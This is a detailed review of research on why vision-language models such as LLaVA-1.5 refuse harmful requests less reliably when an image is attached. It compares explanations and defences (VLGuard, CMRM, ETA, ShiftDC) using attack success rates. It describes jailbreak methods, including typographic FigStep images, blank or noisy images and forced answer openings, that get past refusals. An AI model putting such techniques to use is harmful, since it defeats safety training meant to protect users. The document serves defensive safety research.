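*The VLLM Safety Paradox* attributes the vulnerability to image inputs and rejects forgetting as an explanation. Its evidence is a set of t-SNE plots of last-layer features for safe and unsafe instructions. In the original backbones of three LLaVA models, the two kinds of instruction formed separate groups. In the finished VLMs, the groups stayed mostly separate when the input was only text but mixed when it included an image.

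The text result shows that the finished models still represent a difference between safe and unsafe instructions, but this does not guarantee that they refuse the unsafe ones. The problem with the image result is that the researchers averaged the features over text and visual tokens together. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens usually far outnumber the text tokens, and the dataset pairs the same harmless image with a safe and an unsafe instruction. When the image comes first in the sequence, its vectors are identical in both cases because no position can draw on later ones. The two averages will therefore be similar whatever the model does at the last position.

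*JailBreakV* did report attack success rates, but for the original backbones. Its text jailbreaks succeeded 92.7% of the time on Vicuna-7B without an image, and between 59.9% and 63.2% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on the type of image. The selection of prompts probably explains much of this difference, which could otherwise suggest that vision training made the model safer. The researchers generated 89,940 jailbreak prompts and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models out of eight, including Vicuna-7B. Prompts chosen partly because they work on Vicuna will naturally work less often on a modified version of it.

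A fairer comparison uses Zephyr-7B, a backbone that was not among the eight. It had an ASR of 74.8%, and OmniLMM-12B, a VLM built on it, had 73.1% to 76.6%. So strong jailbreaks do not necessarily work better on a VLM. This conflicts with Pantazopoulos and colleagues' finding that the differences were largest with jailbreak prompts, although they used human labels and different prompts.

The more convincing evidence against forgetting in LLaVA-1.5 is behavioural and comes from the text-only results of Li and colleagues and of Gou and colleagues. Even Zong and colleagues, who argue for forgetting, measured an increase of only 3 points on plain AdvBench requests. Models built on Llama-2-Chat lost considerably more. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning had given Llama-2-Chat firmer refusals than Vicuna had. Forgetting did occur, but its size depended on the backbone and the requests,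 and in LLaVA-1.5 it was too small to explain the failures with images.

### Safety training that never included an image

The missing-data account also started with text models. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The forced opening that Zong and colleagues used is an example. The other is mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) gives the example of Base64, an encoding that turns a request into a string of apparently random characters. A model may have learned to read Base64 from its pretraining data without being trained on any refusals of Base64 requests.

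Images fit this pattern well. After vision training, LLaVA can read the words in a picture, but nobody taught it to refuse harmful requests written there. Images differ from Base64 in when the model learns to handle them. A text model usually acquires its abilities in pretraining, before safety training, whereas a VLM learns to process images afterwards. Its safety training could not have covered images, because the model could not yet receive them. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explicitly extends mismatched generalization to new kinds of input, although in its own experiments text-only unlearning, a method of removing harmful answers, partly carried over to images.

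If missing safety data weakened refusals, supplying that data should restore them. Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard dataset to supply it, with 2,000 training images, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless. The harmful images include hateful memes, deceptive advertisements and private information, and each is paired with one instruction and an answer that explains why the content is harmful. Each harmless image has two instructions, a safe one with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal. GPT-4 with vision wrote the instructions and answers, about 3,000 pairs in all. Another 1,000 images form the test set.

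The researchers either added VLGuard to the original training data or fine-tuned finished VLMs on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary samples. The second method took less than an hour on two GPUs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also fine-tuned a version on an existing text-only safety dataset, again with 5,000 ordinary samples.

| Model and added safety training | AdvBench (text) | VLGuard, harmful instruction with harmless image | VLGuard, harmful image | FigStep (harmful words in a picture) |
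| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 6.5% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text-only data | 0.0% | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2, none | 19.0% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 93.6% |
| MiniGPT-v2, VLGuard | 3.0% | 5.2% | 12.4% | 2.0% |

After training on text-only data, LLaVA refused all the AdvBench requests but still answered most requests that came with an image. Training on VLGuard removed almost all the unsafe answers to both kinds of request. Mixing VLGuard into LLaVA's second training stage brought the FigStep rate to zero, even though it made up only about 0.3% of the data.

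The two VLGuard columns call for some caution. Some of the instructions are mild or make little sense without the picture. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* gave text models the instructions for harmless images without the images, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.6% of them, though Mistral-7B answered only 20.4%. A rate of 87.5% for LLaVA therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the image disabled a refusal. VLGuard's training and test sets also come from the same process, so a model could learn to recognize harm only as this dataset labels it. FigStep is the stronger test because its pictures of printed requests were not part of the training. Some of the improvement also came with over-refusal.

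In another experiment, Zong and colleagues left out all privacy-related examples and trained on 500 images from the rest. The model still refused all the harmful test images about privacy, so it seems to have learned, or recovered, something more general than which particular images to refuse. The small amount of data needed is consistent with the model having had the ability to refuse all along and only needing to connect it to images. But it is not decisive evidence against forgetting, because a model may also relearn a forgotten ability quickly.

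Lee and colleagues found a similar separation between text and images. Mixing VLGuard into the vision training of Llama-2-Chat lowered the average multimodal ASR from 96.2% to 3.1%, but it lowered the text ASR only from 54.4% to 44.8%. Most of the loss in text refusals therefore remained.

They found the opposite pattern in a VLM based on Tulu-2, a model with the same architecture as Llama 2. Training it on text-only preferences between safer and less safe answers lowered the text ASR from 64.7% to 40.9%, but the multimodal ASR only from 95.4% to 90.8%. When the preference data included images, the multimodal ASR fell to 14.0% and the text ASR to 19.5%. If forgetting were the only cause, we would not expect refusals with and without images to change so independently.

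### Harmful images or any images?

The claim that safety data were missing can mean two things. The narrow version is that training lacked harmful images paired with refusals. The model would then fail on a picture of a bomb, or on an image of a written request for a phishing e-mail, because it was never trained to refuse such images. The broad version is that training lacked safety examples with any image at all. The model would then never have been trained to refuse when visual tokens were present, whatever the image showed.

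A blank image can be used to test the two versions against each other. Suppose a user types the phishing request in full and attaches a white square. The image contains nothing harmful, and the backbone learned to refuse text of this kind, so under the narrow version the refusal should hold as well as it does without the image. In Li and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5 refused less reliably with a blank image than with no image, which is consistent with the broad version.

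This is evidence against the narrow version as a complete explanation, but harmful images may still add a problem of their own, since a harmful photograph raised the rate further in the same test. The broad version is also hard to reconcile with the pilot study for MM-SafetyBench, where irrelevant photographs did not raise LLaVA's attack success rate, even though safety training had covered neither them nor white squares.

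VLGuard's success doesn't show which version is right, because the dataset supplies both kinds of missing example. It pairs harmful images with answers that explain the harm, and harmless images with refusals of harmful text. Training one model on each kind of example and testing both models on both kinds of input would be more informative. If training on refusals of harmful text beside harmless images were enough to make a model refuse harmful images, that would support the broad version.

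### What each account predicts

In Zou and colleagues' version of the activation-shift account, adding an image moves the activations towards those of harmless requests, so the backbone treats a harmful request as safer than it is. If so, reversing this shift while the model runs should restore refusals without any training. The forgetting account gives little reason to expect that, since correcting the activations does not restore what training removed from the weights. The narrow missing-data account, in which the model never learned to connect harmful pictures with refusing, gives little reason to expect it either.

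The broad missing-data account is less specific because it concerns what the training set lacked, not how an input the training didn't cover affects the activations. If a correction moved the activations back to where text requests normally put them, they would be in a region that safety training did cover, and the model might well refuse. A successful correction would therefore confirm the activation-shift account's main prediction without contradicting the broad account.

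Replacing a harmful image with a caption also fails to distinguish the activation-shift account from either version of the missing-data account. The caption removes the visual tokens and puts the harm into words, so all three predict that refusals will return. Only forgetting predicts that refusals will stay weak, and only to the extent that the VLM's refusals of ordinary text are weak.

The table presents each account as if it were the full explanation. "Return" means that refusals recover to roughly the level of the original backbone.

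| Test | Forgetting | Narrow missing data | Broad missing data | Activation shift | Where predictions coincide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful text without an image | Refusals weaker than the backbone's | Refusals hold | Refusals hold | Refusals hold | All except forgetting |
| Harmful text with a blank image | No further loss | No further loss | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken, if the blank image causes the shift | Forgetting with narrow; broad with activation shift |
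| Caption in place of a harmful image | Refusals stay as weak as for other text | Refusals return | Refusals return | Refusals return | All except forgetting |
| Text-only safety training | Refusals return with and without images | No help with harmful images | Little help with any image | Little help with any image, unless training also alters the shift | Broad with activation shift; narrow agrees for harmful images |
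| Multimodal safety training | Refusals return | Refusals return, if the data include harmful images | Refusals return | Refusals return, if training offsets the shift | All four |
| Correction without training | Little effect | Little effect | No firm prediction, but recovery would fit | Refusals return | Forgetting with narrow; broad is compatible with activation shift |

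## October 2024: the shift in activations is measured

In October 2024, Liu, Shang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, and Amazon's AWS AI Labs tested the activation-shift explanation. They suspected that the shift arises because developers train the vision and language parts separately. They compared how often models gave unsafe responses with and without an image, plotted the activations, and then built a correction, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), that pushes the activations back while the model runs. The final version of the paper appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2025.

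### Five versions of each request

Each VLM received the same harmful request in five versions. Three included an image: the original photograph, a blank image, or the photograph with Gaussian noise (random variation in the pixels, meant to destroy the content). The other two were text only, one with a caption of the photograph and one with just the request.

The three models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V. All of them connect a CLIP encoder to a Vicuna backbone, so the results cover only one family of designs. The first dataset was VLSafe, the set of 1,110 requests that Gou and colleagues had also used. The second consisted of 330 prompts from JailbreakLLMs, a collection of jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sources. The researchers paired these prompts with photographs from the COCO dataset. In the main text they describe the photographs as related to the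 prompts, but in the appendix they describe them as random. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

| Model and dataset | Original image | Blank image | Noisy image | Text with caption | Text alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 61.53% | 56.87% | 57.21% | 5.52% | 1.91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 31.80% | 38.51% | 32.88% | 1.25% | 0.68% |
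| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 57.09% | 52.36% | 55.29% | 5.32% | 4.13% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, JailbreakLLMs | 21.52% | 23.94% | 25.76% | 4.85% | 12.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, JailbreakLLMs | 12.42% | 16.29% | 14.77% | 1.82% | 3.03% |
| ShareGPT4V, JailbreakLLMs | 19.32% | 23.86% | 24.24% | 8.33% | 10.23% |

On VLSafe, the original photographs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate by 60 points over text alone, and a blank image raised it by 55. For the 13B model, the blank image raised the rate more than the photographs did. In Li and colleagues' earlier test, a blank image added only 28 points for LLaVA-1.5, but the model ended up at a similar rate (54%). The rise is larger on VLSafe mainly because LLaVA refuses nearly all of those requests when they come without an image.

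LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to only 5.5% of the requests with captions. Since a caption gives the model roughly the same information as the photograph, this result helps rule out that information as the cause of the weakened refusals.

The gap is much smaller on JailbreakLLMs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the original photograph added 9 points to the rate for text alone, and the blank image added 11. Adding a caption to the text lowered the rate by 8 points, almost as much as the photograph raised it. Poorly matching photographs can't explain the smaller gap, since a blank image matches nothing and still had nearly its full effect on VLSafe. The judge may have counted many answers to milder prompts as safe in all five versions, which would leave less room for a difference, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

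### What the clusters in the plot can show

The researchers recorded the last-token activation at the top layer for all five versions of each request. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted each activation along the first two directions. This reduced each activation from thousands of numbers to a point in two dimensions.

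In all three models, the two text-only versions fell in one area of the map and the three versions with images fell in another. The separation was clearer on VLSafe than on JailbreakLLMs. Liu and colleagues concluded that an image moves the activations away from the distribution the backbone had been optimised for.

Separate clusters show that the activation encodes whether the input contains an image. A VLM has to encode something like this to answer questions about pictures, so harmless requests would presumably form two clusters as well. Because the plot contains only harmful requests, it can't show whether the distance between the clusters is related to refusal.

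The plot is harder to interpret because it shows top-layer activations, from which the model computes the first word of its answer. On VLSafe, the model nearly always refuses when given text alone but often answers when an image is added. The activations would differ because the first words differ, whatever caused the model to answer. The separation may therefore be partly an effect of the unsafe answers. On JailbreakLLMs, the clusters were less distinct and behaviour also differed less, which fits this explanation and the activation-shift account equally well.

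### Deriving the correction

CMRM starts from an assumption about how an image affects the activation. Take a request $T$ with image $I$ and a meaningless image $I'$, such as a blank one, with $\varnothing$ again for no image. At a given layer, Liu and colleagues assume that

$$\mathbf{h}(I,T) = \mathbf{h}^*(I,T) + \alpha\,[\mathbf{h}(I',T) - \mathbf{h}(\varnothing,T)]$$

The term $\mathbf{h}^*$ is an ideal activation that contains the useful information from the image but stays in the region the backbone handles well. The bracketed term is the activation shift that a meaningless image causes. The coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that shift is present in the real activation. The researchers call this an interpolation, although the formula is a sum.

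The ideal activation is unknown, but the other three can be measured by running the model. With $\mathbf{h}_o$ for the original image, $\mathbf{h}_c$ for the meaningless image and $\mathbf{h}_t$ for text alone, rearranging gives

$$\mathbf{h}^* = \mathbf{h}_o + \alpha(\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_c)$$

Suppose again that the phishing request has activation $(5, 5)$ as text and $(2, 2)$ with the office photograph, and that replacing the photograph with a blank image gives $(3, 2)$. The difference $\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_c$ is $(2, 3)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected activation is $(2, 2) + (2, 3) = (4, 5)$, which is back among the harmful text requests of the earlier example. The remaining difference from $(5, 5)$ is $(-1, 0)$, which the method attributes to the content of the photograph.

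The formula treats the effect of having an image and the effect of its content as separate and additive. Neural networks are not linear, so this can only be an approximation. When the input is the meaningless image itself, $\mathbf{h}_o$ equals $\mathbf{h}_c$, and the formula with $\alpha = 1$ returns exactly the text-only activation. Success on blank images is therefore almost guaranteed, provided that the last-token activation controls the answer, so real photographs are a harder test.

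The shift vector comes in two versions. In the sample-level version, the researchers compute it separately for each request $i$ and layer $l$:

$$\mathbf{v}^{(l)}_{i} = \mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{t,i} - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{c,i}$$

This requires two extra passes through the model, one without an image and one with a meaningless image. The dataset-level version computes the same differences for a set of anchor requests and takes their first principal component, which gives one vector per layer to use for all later inputs. The anchor set contained 20% of each safety dataset and some samples from LLaVA-Bench-Coco, a set of ordinary questions about pictures. In both versions, CMRM then changes the last-token activation at every layer and leaves the visual tokens in the input.

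### Two problems in the published equations

The final equation, as printed, has the wrong sign for the sample-level version. The derivation adds $\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_c$ to the activation, but the equation for the correction itself reads

$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{\text{aligned}} = \mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{o} - \mathbf{v}^{(l)}$$

and $\mathbf{v}$ is again $\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_c$. In the example, this would move the activation from $(2, 2)$ to $(0, -1)$, further from the text version. The preprint has this mismatch, and Liu and colleagues kept it in the ACL version. It is probably a slip in writing, because their appendix contains a plot in which the corrected activations move towards those of text inputs. The coefficient $\alpha$ is also missing from the final equation, although the experiments vary it.

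The other problem, with the dataset-level vector, is harder to dismiss as a slip. PCA normally subtracts the average from the data before finding the direction of greatest variation. If the differences for three requests are $(4, 1)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(4, -1)$, their mean is $(4, 0)$, which is the shift they share. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, so the first principal component is $(0, 1)$, at a right angle to the shared shift. This component describes how the image's effect varies between requests rather than the effect they share.

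Without the subtraction, the component in this example would point along the mean. The researchers may have skipped that step or added the mean back later, but the paper doesn't say. A principal component also has length 1 and no fixed sign, so the formula doesn't determine how far or in which direction to move the activation. Anyone who wants to reproduce the dataset-level results has to settle these points first. The sample-level version doesn't use PCA, so it avoids these problems.

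### Unsafe rates and usefulness after the correction

The next table gives the unsafe rates for inputs with the original image. It also gives two measures of usefulness: GPT-4's scores for answers on LLaVA-Bench-Coco, relative to reference answers, and accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Correction | VLSafe, unsafe | JailbreakLLMs, unsafe | LLaVA-Bench-Coco | ScienceQA |
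| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 61.53% | 21.52% | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | dataset-level | 5.41% | 8.33% | 78.7 | 65.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | sample-level | 3.15% | 4.55% | 77.3 | 66.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 31.80% | 12.42% | 89.7 | 73.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | dataset-level | 4.95% | 4.92% | 90.5 | 73.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | sample-level | 0.79% | 3.03% | 89.6 | 72.7 |
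| ShareGPT4V | none | 57.09% | 19.32% | 92.3 | 66.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | dataset-level | 1.91% | 3.79% | 90.1 | 65.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | sample-level | 1.46% | 1.14% | 91.4 | 66.1 |

These are large reductions. CMRM brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on VLSafe close to the model's text-only rate of 1.91% without changing the weights. Training on VLGuard lowered the VLSafe rate to between 0.23% and 2.03%. CMRM did less well in a comparison published in March 2026.

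With blank images, the sample-level correction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on VLSafe from 56.87% to 1.24%, as expected from the algebra. Liu and colleagues write that the sample-level correction consistently does better than the dataset-level one, but ShareGPT4V's rate in the same test was higher with the sample-level correction (5.52%) than with the dataset-level one (1.58%).

The corrected rates appear to come from requests outside the anchor set. For example, 1.24% is 11 out of 888, and 888 is 80% of VLSafe. The uncorrected 61.53% fits only the full set of 1,110. The two rates therefore cover slightly different requests, but this can hardly matter for a drop of more than 50 points.

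Unsafe rates were lower when CMRM corrected more layers. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the unsafe rate on VLSafe was 4.32% when CMRM changed all 32 layers, 10.18% for layers 4 to 28 and 16.94% for layers 5 to 24. ShareGPT4V was less sensitive, with rates of 1.91%, 2.25% and 3.49%. Unsafe rates also generally fell as the correction strength $\alpha$ rose from 0.7 to 1.0. Values above 1.0 sometimes lowered them further but often made the answers less useful.

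The researchers also computed the dataset-level vectors from VLSafe alone and applied them to JailbreakLLMs. With the original images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate was 6.06%, slightly lower than with the mixed anchor set. ShareGPT4V's was 6.82%, higher than with the mixed set but still well below the uncorrected 19.32%. The vectors evidently capture something that is not specific to one list of requests.

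Some of the safe answers may reflect confusion. Liu and colleagues print several replies to a request for ways to hurt people with skis. With the sample-level correction at $\alpha = 0.7$, LLaVA-1.5-7B replied that using skis to cause harm is not appropriate. At $\alpha = 1.0$, it replied "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." A judge would probably count both as safe, but only the first clearly refuses the request. The dataset-level correction at $\alpha = 1.0$ produced general advice on skiing responsibly, which is safe but not a refusal.

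A buildup of corrections could explain the confused reply. A change at layer 1 carries through to layer 2, where CMRM makes another. If the vectors come from uncorrected runs, the activation could end up well past the text region by the top layer.

The usefulness scores fell by about two points at most, which suggests that the models could still use the images. But the anchor set included samples from LLaVA-Bench-Coco, so that benchmark was not entirely independent of the correction. Neither benchmark measures over-refusal. A question such as how to shoot a photo, with a picture attached, would have better tested whether the corrected models had become too cautious.

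### Replacing visual tokens with words

Also in October 2024, Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) tested a related explanation at the input of the backbone in *ETA*. They suspected that refusals fail because visual tokens, unlike text tokens, are not limited to the backbone's word vectors. To test this, they replaced each visual token with the word vector closest to it in direction and passed the result to the backbone. This experiment was separate from their defence, ETA, which checks images and answers and steers unsafe answers towards safer ones.

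The replacement tokens did not form sentences. For a picture of knives, they included fragments such as "Gunife" and many repetitions of "weapons". The researchers compared unsafe rates before and after the replacement on the harmful requests of SPA-VL, a multimodal safety dataset, and on 100 random requests from VLSafe.

| Model | SPA-VL, visual tokens | SPA-VL, nearest words | VLSafe sample, visual tokens | VLSafe sample, nearest words |
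| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04% | 39.25% | 78% | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75% | 24.91% | 61% | 41% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79% | 35.09% | 77% | 47% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55% | 21.51% | 15% | 7% |

The rate fell in all eight comparisons, and Ding and colleagues took this as direct evidence that outlying visual tokens are the main reason refusals fail. But the rate could also have fallen because turning the picture of knives into the word "weapons" adds harmful text, which the backbone has learned to refuse. The same ambiguity affected Gou and colleagues' captions.

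Two results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. VLSafe's photographs are harmless and would seldom turn into harmful words, yet the rates there fell by up to 38 points. When Ding and colleagues instead chose the nearest word by Euclidean distance, the words were less relevant to the picture, but the rate on SPA-VL still fell by 8 points, compared with 7 for the original method.

After the replacement, LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave unsafe answers to 40% of the VLSafe sample, even though every vector in its input came from the backbone's own vocabulary. Liu and colleagues found a rate of about 2% on that dataset for text alone, and the use of a different judge is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The blank-image studies lacked a control that replaced the visual tokens with a long run of meaningless text tokens, and this experiment comes fairly close to one. It suggests that several hundred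 garbled tokens weaken refusals even when they are real words, and that the unusual position of visual tokens adds to this. How much each effect contributes is uncertain, because the sample had only 100 requests and there is no text-only rate for the same sample.

### From a working correction to a cause

CMRM restored most refusals by changing only the activation at the last position, without examples of refusals or new training. This fits Gou and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 could still refuse such requests, and it is evidence against the forgetting account.

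Liu and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones, so their results leave open whether the shift caused the unsafe answers. Pushing an activation far enough in almost any direction might disrupt a harmful answer. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) later made the comparison with random vectors in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, using a method close to CMRM. They computed the mean activation shift that harmless images caused and subtracted it at a single layer.

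When an image was added to 63 requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused as text, the model refused only 15.9% of them. Subtracting the mean activation shift at layer 16 raised the refusal rate to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. The direction of the correction therefore matters, and the mean shift worked better than the random vector in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer across five VLMs.

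The size of the benefit is less certain, because Yin and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases. When they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge instead, the average gain across the 15 combinations fell from 41 points to 8, mostly because this judge already counted 81% to 95% of the uncorrected answers as refusals. Their audit also includes a "CMRM-like" method, but it uses the difference between refused and answered text requests, so its scores do not measure the method Liu and colleagues proposed.

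Testing a random vector does not rule out that the correction works because it contains a refusal direction. LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses almost all VLSafe requests as text but answers more than half when a blank image is added, so the difference between its activations with and without the image must include the difference between being about to refuse and being about to answer. Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding a refusal direction can make text models refuse even harmless requests. Adding one to a VLM could therefore restore refusals whatever had weakened them, including a lack of safety data with images.

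The usefulness scores are some evidence against this, since a vector that simply forced refusals should have ruined the answers to ordinary questions about pictures. A more direct test would compute the shift using only harmless requests, which the model answers with or without an image. If that vector also restored refusals of harmful requests, the effect of the image itself would be the more likely cause. Liu and colleagues included harmless samples in their anchor set but never used them alone.

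Even that result would not explain why the shift arose. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the separate training of the vision and language parts, but they did not vary the training. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, examined when the gap between image and text embeddings appears. In a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the distance between image and text embeddings was already more than 30 times the distance among text embeddings after the first training stage, which trains only the projector. Across a handful of VLMs, a larger gap was associated with a higher unsafe rate (a correlation of 0.71). The gap therefore arose before the backbone's weights change in stage 2. But these measurements are of visual and text tokens, so connecting them to the last-token activation is still an inference.

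## February 2025: the shift is split into a safety part and the rest

CMRM corrects for the overall effect of adding an image. In February 2025, Zou and colleagues proposed that only the part of the activation shift that makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one weakens refusals. The rest carries information about the image that the model needs. They called the problem "safety perception distortion" and built a correction, Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration (ShiftDC), that removes only the part affecting safety. They published their measurements in a preprint that month and presented the paper at NeurIPS later that year.

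### The same request with an image or a caption

To measure the shift, Zou and colleagues replaced each image with a caption and compared the two. They took 160 harmful instructions from MM-SafetyBench, in which the text is neutral and the harmful content is in the image. Each instruction came in three versions, with a generated picture, a printed phrase, or both. The VLM captioned all 480 images. The captioning prompt included the user's request so that the description would cover whatever the request referred to.

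For the phishing request, the image version might pair a picture of the printed words "phishing e-mail" with a question about how to write the thing in the picture. The text version would pair the same question with a caption saying that the picture contains those words. Ideally, both inputs carry the same information in different forms. But only the text version names the harm in the text prompt, and Wei and colleagues later objected that such rewritten prompts confound the comparison.

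The harmless set was 160 instructions from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, with matching captions and printed versions. LLaVA was trained on this kind of data, so the harmless inputs were probably also more similar to its training data than the harmful ones were.

All the harmful instructions came from eight of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios, including fraud and hate speech. The researchers left out political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice because the models rarely refuse these requests even as text. Without refused text requests, they would have no contrast from which to compute a safety direction.

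### What the probes found

The researchers trained linear probes to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones by their last-token activations. They used 128 instructions of each kind for training and the other 32 for testing. Accuracy was about 90% on text inputs and about 65% on inputs with images, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few test instructions, either figure could be off by several points, but a 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

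A probe trained only on text classified about 70% of the harmful image inputs as safe. This matters more than the drop in accuracy because it suggests that images move activations in a particular direction and don't just make the two classes harder to separate. The evidence is modest, though, because a boundary fitted to text could put almost any share of image inputs on its safe side if images moved activations for reasons unrelated to harm.

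### The safety direction and the activation shift

The safety direction $\mathbf{s}^{(l)}$ is the difference of means $\mathbf{r}^{(l)}$ with the opposite sign, so it points from harmful to harmless. Zou and colleagues calculated it from the captioned text inputs alone. For a request $T$ with image $I$ and caption $C$, the activation shift is

$$\mathbf{m}^{(l)} = \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(I,T) - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(C,T)$$

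The cosine between the two vectors measures how closely the shift follows the safety direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{m}, \mathbf{s}) = \frac{\mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{m}\| \, \|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 would mean that the image moves the activation straight towards the harmless requests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions have cosines very close to 0. Yin and colleagues put the typical size of these cosines at about 0.013 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

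Zou and colleagues calculated the cosine for four groups of harmful inputs and compared it with each group's attack success rate. The groups were the full set of harmful image inputs, the inputs that the model answered, the inputs that it refused, and a set with blank images. The cosine was above 0.7 for the answered inputs and below 0.2 for the refused ones. Because the set with blank images also had a positive cosine and a positive attack success rate, the researchers concluded that the shift comes from the visual modality itself and not only from what an image shows.

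### How much the relation to attack success shows

A relation based on four points is thin to begin with, and two of the four have rates fixed in advance. The answered group has an attack success rate of 100% because the researchers selected it for being answered, and the refused group has 0% for the corresponding reason. The full set adds little either. If a share $p$ of its requests was answered, its average shift is a mixture of the other two:

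$$\bar{\mathbf{m}}_{\text{all}} = p\,\bar{\mathbf{m}}_{\text{answered}} + (1-p)\,\bar{\mathbf{m}}_{\text{refused}}$$

Its component along the safety direction must therefore lie between theirs, whatever causes the model to answer, so the blank images are the only independent point.

Sorting requests by outcome also makes a high cosine between the shift and the safety direction likely for the answered group. Like CMRM's vectors, this group's shift includes the change from refusing to answering, whatever caused it. The safety direction includes the same change, because the backbone usually refuses the harmful text requests and answers the harmless ones.

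The cosine also ignores distance. A shift half as long has the same cosine but may not take the activation across the boundary. Distance seems to matter in practice, because Yin and colleagues found that harmless and jailbreak images move activations in nearly the same direction. At the middle layer they tested in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two average shifts had a cosine of 0.95, and the main difference was that jailbreak images moved the activations further. The cosine between the two shifts was at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations of model and layer.

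The same audit gives some independent support for the positive sign of the cosine. Yin and colleagues computed a refusal direction from text requests that models refused or answered, and compared it with the average shift caused by harmless images. The cosine was positive in all 15 combinations, averaging 0.35 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.65. The audit's defences subtract both vectors to restore refusals, so the positive sign presumably means that images move activations partly towards those of answered requests. But the researchers measured the shift on requests that the models had refused as text, so part of this overlap may also come from models switching from refusing to answering.

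A stronger test, which neither group ran, would measure how far each image shifts the model's activations on harmless requests, which it answers anyway. It would then check whether the images that cause the largest shifts also weaken refusals of harmful requests the most.

### Removing only the safety part

ShiftDC splits the activation shift into a component along the safety direction and a remainder at a right angle to it. Projection gives the safety component:

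$$\mathrm{proj}_{\mathbf{s}}(\mathbf{m}) = \frac{\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{s}\|^2}\,\mathbf{s}$$

The corrected activation starts from the captioned version of the request and adds only the remainder. Since $\mathbf{m}$ is the difference between the image and caption versions, this is the same as subtracting the safety component from the image version:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}(C,T) + \big(\mathbf{m} - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathbf{s}}(\mathbf{m})\big) = \mathbf{h}(I,T) - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathbf{s}}(\mathbf{m})$$

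In an invented two-dimensional example, the first axis runs from harmful to harmless, with the boundary at 0. Captioned harmful requests average $(-2, 0)$ and captioned harmless ones average $(2, 0)$, so $\mathbf{s} = (4, 0)$. Adding an image to a harmful request at $(-2, 0)$ shifts it by $(3, 4)$ to $(1, 4)$, which is on the harmless side of the boundary, so the model answers.

The projection is

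$$\frac{(3,4)\cdot(4,0)}{16}\,(4,0) = \frac{12}{16}\,(4,0) = (3,0)$$

Subtracting the safety part returns the request to $(-2, 4)$, which is on the harmful side again and keeps the 4 on the second axis, which stands for the picture's content. The cosine between the shift and the safety direction is $3/5 = 0.6$. A shift of $(1.5, 2)$ would have the same cosine but leave the request at $(-0.5, 2)$, where the model would still refuse.

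Adding the same image moves a harmless request from $(2, 0)$ to $(5, 4)$, and ShiftDC returns it to $(2, 4)$, which is still on the safe side of the boundary. Pushing every input a fixed distance towards refusal, by contrast, could also move harmless requests across the boundary.

The correction depends on the caption because it always gives the activation the same first coordinate as the captioned request. Suppose a caption leaves out the harmful detail and puts the request at $(1, 0)$, while the image moves it to $(-1, 4)$, where the model would refuse. ShiftDC would move it to $(1, 4)$, undoing the shift that would have correctly led to a refusal. The published formula makes no exception for shifts in the harmful direction.

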